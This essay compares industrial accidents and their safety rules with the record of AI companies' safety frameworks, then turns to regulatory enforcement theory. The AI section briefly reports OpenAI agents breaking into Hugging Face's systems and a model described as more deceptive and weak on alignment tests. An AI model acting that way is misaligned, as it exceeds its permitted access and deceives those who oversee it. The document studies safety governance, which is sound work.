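Following these rules would have taken money or time, and the refinery had been short of both. Between 1992 and 1999 its fixed costs fell by 52 per cent and its maintenance spending by 41 per cent. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25 per cent. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. It reduced its central training staff from 28 to eight. By March 2005 the unit's operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

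A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), was more cautious about motive. The panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker and including Nancy Leveson, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. This is consistent with the Board's account, because an executive can order every refinery to cut its costs by a quarter without intending that any particular repair be left undone. Under its charter, the panel was also not to apportion blame or duplicate the search for causes. It did find that every refinery had serious deviations from safe operating practice and tolerated them.

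### Injury rates as a measure of safety

BP's managers thought Texas City was getting safer because fewer people were getting hurt. The Independent Safety Review Panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. Such accidents have different causes from falls and vehicle accidents, and they are so rare that a refinery's injury rate can look good for years while the danger of an explosion grows.

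The bonus scheme at Texas City reinforced the mistake. Half of the bonus depended on cost targets and a tenth on safety. For 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. In July 2004 the refinery reported its best rate ever, though three workers died there that year. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery also tracked whether staff completed their process-safety tasks, such as correcting faults found by audits, but it removed that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager in charge linked the fall to the change in the formula, though the cuts could also explain it.

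The refinery also tried enforcement. After an internal review in 2004 found breaches of safety rules, its leader announced a "culture of discipline", with punishment for wilful violations. Discipline appealed partly because the refinery wanted to save capital. Under a strategy presented that July, it would rely where possible on people following procedures instead of on new equipment, leaving staff what the strategy paper called a "shrinking margin for human error". Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees that winter reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. According to a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, the refinery would probably kill someone within 18 months, and staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

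Supporters of enforcement can fairly reply that the discipline drive targeted the wrong people. It did not discipline the managers who had left the vent stack in place, and the federal safety regulator had not acted against them before the explosion either. In 1992 the regulator cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP 21 million dollars.

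### Deepwater Horizon

BP spent the next few years building a company-wide system for managing operating risks. On 20 April 2010, gas from its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. BP had planned the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew. BP's new system did not apply to the rig because Transocean had its own. The two companies had a document that was supposed to connect their safety rules, but the Chemical Safety Board later found that this document dealt with six matters of personal safety, such as the height at which workers needed protection from falls, and did not mention losing control of the well. On the day of the explosion, managers from both companies were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day.

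The crew were closing the well temporarily so that the rig could leave. The National Commission that President Obama appointed to study the blowout reported in January 2011 that BP's engineers had changed the plan several times in the preceding week or so, and that the rig got the final version on the morning of the disaster. The final version called for replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater far below the seabed before setting a second cement plug. This removed much of the weight holding back the oil and gas, so the cement already at the bottom had to hold on its own.

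The Commission found no sign that anyone had formally reviewed the risks of these changes. BP had a process for reviewing changes and had used it days earlier for the choice of steel casing, but late changes to drilling procedures apparently did not normally go through it.

The crew then tested whether the cement was holding by lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for rising pressure or flow. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which they should have recognized as a sign that the well was leaking. They repeated the test on a narrower pipe connected to the same well, where nothing flowed, and accepted an explanation that the weight of fluid above had caused the first reading. Two pipes open to the same space should give matching results, so the difference needed explaining before anyone went on. The regulations did not require the test, and neither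 they nor the companies had a written procedure for running it or a stated result that counted as failure, so the crew had no rule to break.

People also ignored other safeguards. In February, laboratory tests by Halliburton, the contractor that supplied the cement, indicated that a mixture very similar to the one used in the well was unstable. Both Halliburton and BP had the results in March, and neither acted on them.

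### Fantasy documents

BP also had a plan for dealing with a large oil spill in the Gulf, as American law required. The Commission found that the plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the wildlife to protect, though none of them live there. Someone had copied the material from a government website without checking that it applied to the Gulf. Other oil companies' plans for the Gulf were nearly identical. BP claimed in the plan that it could call on equipment to recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. By the government's estimate, the well released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days and skimming vessels collected about 3 per cent of it, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day.

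The American sociologist Lee Clarke had called plans like this "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). They are plans for events that nobody knows how to control, and they serve mainly to convince the public, regulators and the organisation itself that somebody does. His examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, protecting civilians in a nuclear war and cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. The Exxon Valdez spill tested the Alaskan plan in 1989. Planners make such plans seem plausible by comparing the unknown event with a familiar one, for example by treating an evacuation under fallout as a heavy rush hour. Clarke does not think the planners are usually lying, since many believe what they write.

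His account explains why companies would claim a capacity they did not have, which the idea of lazy copying does not. A company that needs a permit to drill has to say how it would handle the worst spill its well could cause. If nobody can recover most of the oil from a blowout a mile under the sea, an honest company would have to say so and might lose its permit. The requirement to show adequate capacity was unworkable in the strict sense, so the companies met it on paper, which was the only way they could.

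A fantasy document can be hard to tell from an ordinary plan for something that has not happened yet. Every plan for a rare disaster is partly untested, and even a hopeless spill plan may leave a company with boats, telephone numbers and people who have met each other. It helps to check whether the plan's figures come from anything that has worked under similar conditions. The recovery figure was the sum of the equipment's rated capacities, so it did not reflect how much oil crews could recover from a thin, spreading slick in rough water.

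### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a compartment with no automatic fire extinguishing system.

Eighteen months earlier, the Nimrod had passed a special examination meant to find such dangers. Regulations introduced in 2002 required each military aircraft to have a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that its risks are under control. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the third, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation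 of Deviance* reports that the work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), judged the Nimrod safety case worthless. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said that 40 per cent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

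Everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. Over that time fuel leaks had become familiar, which Haddon-Cave calls a normalization of deviance. The people writing the safety case were therefore looking for documents to support a conclusion they already held. He saw other failings in military safety cases generally. Consultants, some of whom had never visited the aircraft, wrote at great length and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as designed, without allowing for wear. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound.

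The review says that the loss "would have been avoided" if those responsible had drawn up the safety case with proper care (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). This claim is probably too confident. A careful team would very likely have noticed hot pipes close to leaking fuel, but someone would still have had to pay for a change or ground the aircraft during a period of cuts and heavy use. At Texas City, engineers had identified the vent stack as unsafe several times, but it was still there when it killed people.

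*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, an unsigned web page, says that Haddon-Cave's review ignored evidence of failings from the mid-1980s and traced them back only to 1998. If that is right, the reorganisation and cuts that followed the 1998 defence review explain less than Haddon-Cave suggests, but the reasons for calling the safety case a paper exercise would still hold.

### Which rules failed

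Sorting the rules involved in the three accidents suggests a mix of causes, though the accidents are often cited as failures of compliance or of paperwork alone.

| | Unworkable | Workable and neglected | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Possibly holding the tower near 6.5 feet on automatic control while the level swung | Opening the outlet valve, replacing the vent stack, reviewing safety before start-up, supervising it | How to handle level swings, how to stop and resume a start-up, how to hand over between shifts |
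| Deepwater Horizon | Showing that the company could recover the oil from the worst blowout | Acting on the cement tests | A pass mark for the pressure test, risk review of late changes to procedures, joint rules on controlling the well |
| Nimrod | Possibly rebuilding a full design-stage argument for a 40-year-old aircraft | Finding each serious hazard and dealing with it | An audit of whether the argument was sound |

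The first column is the shortest, and two of its three entries are doubtful. One Texas City start-up stayed within limits, which shows that it was possible but not that crews could do it reliably. For Nimrod, two safety engineers at the University of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, thought it counterproductive to write the safety case that the designers should have produced decades earlier. They wanted people to start from the hazards of the aircraft in service. A rule that encourages people to write a safety case decades late is a bad rule, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could still have found the hot pipe.

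These accidents give little support to the premise that people break rules because they cannot follow them. They give much more support to the third premise, that unacknowledged breaches hide risk from anyone who relies on the paperwork. Executives in London relied on good injury figures, and the Nimrod aircrew relied on a signed safety case, but neither described the danger.

### Firm rules or less paper

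Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on both BP disasters, concludes that hazardous industries need firmer rules and stronger central control. Safety law in Britain and Australia requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves much to their judgement. He argues that people who are behind schedule judge badly, so an organisation should turn its risk assessments into definite rules before work falls behind. The Macondo well was about six weeks late and tens of millions of dollars over budget. If a rule had said that any unexplained pressure in the drill pipe meant a failed test, the crew would have had no reason to debate the result.

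Hopkins also wants engineers to report to a senior safety authority close to the chief executive, not to the manager whose budget they may have to overrule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board draws on his work for the idea that staff learn what matters from what top managers measure and pay for. The board's history of the merger fits his argument. Amoco had a central process-safety group that issued detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up the group and left most safety decisions to the refineries.

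However, BP's head office had plenty of power. It ordered the 25 per cent cut, and the refinery head who refused to carry it out fully was using the local independence that Hopkins distrusts. Hopkins would answer that authority over safety must be separate from authority over costs. A strong central engineer might well have blocked the cut everywhere, but only with the chief executive's backing. Head office also wrote many rules, including a safety policy with 91 mandatory expectations. The Independent Safety Review Panel thought that well-meant programmes from headquarters had overloaded refinery staff and might have made the plants less safe.

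Haddon-Cave gives the best evidence of the harm that safety paperwork can do. He says safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security, and he found the same complaints in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector told the inquiry that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", because the process works only if the people who run the railway do it themselves. Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

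He nonetheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended a short one for each aircraft, which front-line crews and maintainers would help write and update. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 62 of them in full, and rejected the new name. The Authority was set up in April 2010 as a single regulator for military flying.

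Haddon-Cave and Hopkins agree more than their reputations suggest. Both want a strong independent authority, and neither thinks a long document is enough to control a hazard. They differ over how far to trust frontline workers. Hopkins would give them clear limits, while Haddon-Cave would have them help decide which hazards matter. The Texas City operators knew about the swings in the tower's liquid level, which the procedure did not account for, but they did not know that overfilling the tower could kill people. A limit set by engineers or a procedure revised by operators would therefore have dealt with only half of the problem.

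Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own each aircraft's risk case, and that the regulator and the armed services write the cases themselves. This would end the outsourcing, but it is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis, because a regulator that helps write a risk case is poorly placed to say that it is wrong.

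## What happened to AI safety commitments that proved impractical

An AI company writes its own safety framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the text at any time. The road gangs could only break the vibration limit, but a company can rewrite a commitment it cannot or will not keep before it applies, which leaves no violation to point to. Counting violations would therefore miss most of what happened to these commitments. This section instead looks at whether the company met each commitment, broke it, reinterpreted it, or rewrote it before it came due. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has revised its framework often and published a good deal about its own lapses.

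### Four lapses in the first year

Until 2026, Anthropic organised its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. Each level had a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that would let a thief run the model) and a deployment standard to protect against misuse by customers.

In October 2024, a year after the first version, Anthropic published a second and admitted that it had not met the full letter of the old one. Anthropic (2026), a log of the policy's versions, lists four lapses:

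- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own, without revising the policy that specified them.
- They left out some basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, so the tests may have understated what it could do.
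- In one area they used tests that were not designed to give the required warning while a dangerous capability was still about a sixfold scale-up away.

Only the sixfold warning was unworkable. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence, so more effort would not have brought it into compliance, and it changed the text. The missing test techniques were well known, so Anthropic kept the requirement and began tracking the gaps. Each response fit the cause of the failure. The response to the late tests is harder to defend, because Anthropic missed the deadline by three days and then doubled the interval to six months. It wanted to avoid rushed tests, but the change also let models improve for twice as long between tests.

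Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Both the list of lapses and the judgment of their risk are Anthropic's own, but it was more open in publishing a three-day delay than the road company's managers were about the timesheets.

### A footnote changed eight days before it applied

ASL-3 was the first level that required much more than Anthropic was already doing. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning unusually capable employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed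 under ASL-3.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has said staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the standard on the easier reading even without its most laborious new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

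If he is right, Anthropic could not have met the harder reading by the release date, but it chose that date. It could have delayed the model or handled the gap the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a broken pump, by keeping the standard, naming the part it could not yet meet, adding other protection and setting a deadline for meeting it. Instead it narrowed the standard and set no date for the change to expire.

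### Karnofsky's case for reachable goals

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop the idea of these policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing for the rewrite. He wanted the policies to act as forcing functions, meaning public goals that a company would work hard to reach because missing them would be embarrassing. He bases his case for changing Anthropic's policy on how differently its staff responded to two of its goals.

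The goal that worked was making models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make it very hard to get help with chemical and biological weapons this way. Researchers built classifiers, separate models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. Other teams then had to fit the classifiers into the running product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and add the same protection to other companies' platforms. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the work would have stalled without a public commitment that Anthropic's leaders supported. He is unsure whether the work deserved all the effort it got, but he is confident that the policy led people to make that effort.

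The security goal for ASL-4 and beyond failed. Staff understood it to mean protecting the weights from the spies of a well-funded state once models crossed certain thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought might well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. He says the sense of urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the thresholds were a long way off.

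Karnofsky also felt an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. A declaration would have triggered a pause, in which he saw little public benefit. He says the same incentive pushed people to conclude that the safeguards were nearly ready. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Under the pressure Karnofsky describes, a company could follow its policy exactly while the measurement that triggers it gradually shifts. This differs from the quiet neglect at Texas City, where crews departed from the procedure and a computer recorded it, but nobody checked the record. It is closer to what airlines did when they programmed their flight-data systems to report only approaches that exceeded more than one limit. It is also harder for an outsider to catch, because the record would show full compliance.

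One episode fits his account. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had dealt with the risk that models would pursue goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, without the threshold. The pressure may not have decided the matter, since Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised months earlier so that it would not rely on the threshold judgement alone.

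### Whether stopping was ever impossible

Anthropic could keep its commitment even if the higher goals were unachievable, as Karnofsky calls them. It had promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it could always comply by not training or releasing them. Nuclear workers who cannot carry out a step are in the same position, since the rule tells them to stop. Pausing was possible, though costly, even if protecting model weights against a determined state may be unworkable.

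So his argument depends on his view that a pause would not have done any good. He expects some rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but nobody can yet show that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

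This is a serious argument against promising to pause automatically, but a weaker one against every kind of pause. Karnofsky accepts that pausing on its own might someday be Anthropic's best choice, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

### GovAI's three options

Anthropic's commitments had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote in the first version. The footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

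By early 2026, in their analysis, Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause if it lacked the safeguards. It would fall behind and, by its own account, lose its ability to do safety research.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause. Then it would have a reason to argue that its model added little to the risk, even if the model added a lot.
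3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

Williams and Freund prefer the third option. The three options correspond to the main positions on industrial rules, which are to follow the rule as written, grant an exception, or rewrite the rule. Granting an exception looks bad here mainly because Anthropic would have approved its own, as NASA's shuttle managers did. Williams and Freund do not consider an escape clause controlled by an outside body, probably because none was ready to take on that role in February 2026.

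Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The stronger standards, including security against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to try to match any rival's safeguards that worked better at a comparable cost.

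It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so they are better placed to refuse than a shuttle manager was.

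### The complaint about broken trust

Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still thinks it broke them. He argues that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and that even with the advance notice, the change will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never as firm as people believed. Karnofsky points to the escape clause, though he concedes that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But a company gains from being believed, for instance when it recruits staff who worry about safety, so the promise benefited Anthropic even if experts discounted it, and the people who lost out were those who had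 not read the footnote.

The critics also doubt that the new text will restrain the company. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also argues that if its recommendations for the industry are what it takes to keep everyone safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by Anthropic's own account. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company does not match those recommendations.

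Williams and Freund argue that a company which blames competition for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for AI legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

### What Anthropic did next

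Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewer, which partly addresses the complaint that the company evaluates its own work. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

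Anthropic also met several of its new commitments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, about six months after the first, the longest gap the policy allows. By April the company had completed two goals from its Roadmap, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is easy, so this proves little. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a harder goal. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme, and had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. This is the kind of goal Karnofsky wanted, though Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself.

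The more important test of his theory concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the pace of capability improvement.

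The two readings can differ a lot, because progress also depends on computing power. If, for example, progress rose with the square root of researchers' output when computing power was fixed, doubling their output would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would take four times the output. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but for anyone who had read the text the other way, it made the threshold harder to reach.

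Anthropic then declared that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the documents for the company's stock-market flotation. In an amended prospectus filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it did not believe the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

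The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. The new threshold is close to one in the old policy that would have required Anthropic to stop unless it had security it did not expect to achieve. Once a declaration no longer had that consequence, the company made one before it had seen a current model cross the threshold. But legal risk could also explain the declaration, since a company about to sell shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. And under version 3.0, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to little more than pursuing goals from its own Roadmap.

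Anthropic may tighten its policy somewhat. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports, citing the first of those November filings, that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and is considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its pauses

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

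These conditions are better than those in many of NASA's waivers because the public would learn of any exception and OpenAI would have to compare the risks before and after it. However, OpenAI approves the exception itself, and the clause sets no expiry date. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is also easy to meet if the least careful company has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI mostly did the opposite in 2026. In July a group of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that more than a hundred organisations received warnings about runaway agents. By August, as Constantin reported, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The rewrite came just as Astra was approaching the highest threshold, Critical, but it does not seem to have been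 a way to avoid saying so, since OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold.

OpenAI then cancelled the release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that its head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive and had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 444 reports that the company also suspended training of its most advanced models.

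These decisions count against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, but they do not refute it. The training pause may have been short, and OpenAI did not leave the market to its rivals, since it released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after cancelling Astra's successor. The company also acted after embarrassing incidents had become public.

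The written framework may not have required the cancellation. The April 2025 version set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but none for deception itself. If OpenAI was acting on its general judgement that the model was unsafe, the episode shows that a company will sometimes make a large sacrifice for caution, but it is weaker evidence about whether written commitments lead companies to do so.

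### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The September version increased the company's obligations by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and by extending safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

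The February version had also weakened the promise behind the thresholds. Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made a similar move a year later and drew much more criticism for it. Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and then withdrew it, whereas Google DeepMind had promised less from early on. Companies that compare the two cases will learn to promise little, which should worry anyone who wants them to promise more.

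### How the commitments fared

| Commitment | What happened | Could the company have kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models every three months | Broken by three days, then loosened to six months | Yes |
| Anthropic: get a warning a sixfold scale-up ahead | Broken in one area, then rewritten | No, its methods could not do it |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protection against misuse for weapons | Met, May 2025 | Yes |
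| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against most insiders | Rewritten eight days before it applied | Perhaps, by delaying the model |
| Anthropic: affirmative case once AI could replace a junior researcher | Rewritten two weeks after the company said no model had crossed the threshold | Yes |
| Anthropic: pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Rewritten before it came due | Yes, at great cost |
| Anthropic: declare when AI doubles the pace of progress | Reinterpreted in April 2026, declared in November | Yes |
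| Anthropic: Risk Report within six months | Met, August 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI: apply the Critical threshold to Astra | Met, September 2026, by its own account | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: strongest safeguards | Made conditional on rivals, February 2025 | Not yet tested |

Anthropic's outright breaches were small, and it disclosed them itself. It never breached its most demanding commitments because it rewrote them first. This differs from the second premise of the four-premise argument, which predicts that people will keep breaking unworkable rules. Only one commitment in the table was clearly unworkable, and most of those Anthropic rewrote were demanding or had become hard to judge.

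The table contains only commitments that outsiders could track. A company might have neglected others without anyone noticing, as the operators at Texas City did with their procedures over 18 start-ups.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he also oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. This work put him in a good position to judge whether OpenAI's rules were the problem. He wrote in his Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

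He criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this worked for chatbots but makes repeated failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries. He also wants new science to show, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching.

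People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes David Robinson's central comparison, that leading AI companies "need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The mistake does not lead to disaster because the airliner has enough backups.

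Airline audits support Robinson's point about redundancy. Crews deliberately break a rule on about half of all flights, and very few of those flights end in an accident, because other defences hold. But redundancy also lets people stop noticing their deviations, as Rasmussen warned. NASA came to rely on a backup O-ring it had already classified as unreliable. Airlines and nuclear plants also have an outside body that can stop them, which Robinson mentions only briefly. He told the interviewer that government could make such redundancy "an expectation".

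OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The events of September partly support this claim. But Robinson's objection would still apply, because a company that stops after each failure is finding its limits by trial and error.

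## Persuasion or penalties: responsive regulation and the laws on AI frameworks

Nuclear plants and airlines answer to regulators who can shut them down but rarely do. When an inspector finds a fault, she usually talks to the managers, agrees on a repair and checks later that they made it. The disagreement over whether she should rely on persuasion or penalties is much the same as the one about road gangs and pilots.

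Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators need both persuasion and penalties, and should start with persuasion.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the inspector explains the fault and tries to persuade the company to fix it. If the company stalls, she sends a formal warning. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a suspended licence and then a revoked one. Once the company repairs the fault, the regulator goes back to persuading. The pyramid narrows because few companies should need the severe penalties if all know they exist.

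The reasoning comes from a repeated game that the political scientist John Scholz applied to regulation in the 1980s. The table shows one year of the game, with illustrative points.

| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 3, regulator 3 | Company 0, regulator 5 |
| Company evades | Company 5, regulator 0 | Company 1, regulator 1 |

If the regulator and the company meet only once, the company does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator also does better by punishing, since it can extract extra concessions even from a company that complies. Each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3.

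Suppose the regulator and the company meet every year, and the regulator responds to what the company did the year before. A company that evades once and then complies again gains 2 points in the first year and loses 3 in the second. It no longer benefits from evading if it values a point next year at more than two-thirds of a point today.

This works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the worst the regulator can do is impose a fine so small that an evading company still gets 4 points. The company then earns 5 points in the first year and 4 in every later one, compared with 3 a year for complying, so it will evade however much it cares about the future. Persuasion fails too, because the company has nothing to fear from ignoring it. A severe penalty fails in the same way if nobody believes the regulator will use it. An agency whose only penalty is closing a factory has this problem,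 because it would not do that over a late form.

The game also assumes that the regulator can see whether the company complied. At Texas City nobody was checking the computer records of the start-ups, so the regulator had nothing to respond to.

### Inspectors who go by the book

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described the harm done by too much punishment in *Going by the Book* (1982). Agencies write rules with the worst companies in mind, and an inspector who applies them literally to everyone will penalise good companies for breaches that endanger nobody. Those companies then do the legal minimum, contest every citation and stop telling inspectors about their problems. Bardach and Kagan prefer an inspector who overlooks a trivial breach if the company quickly corrects a serious one.

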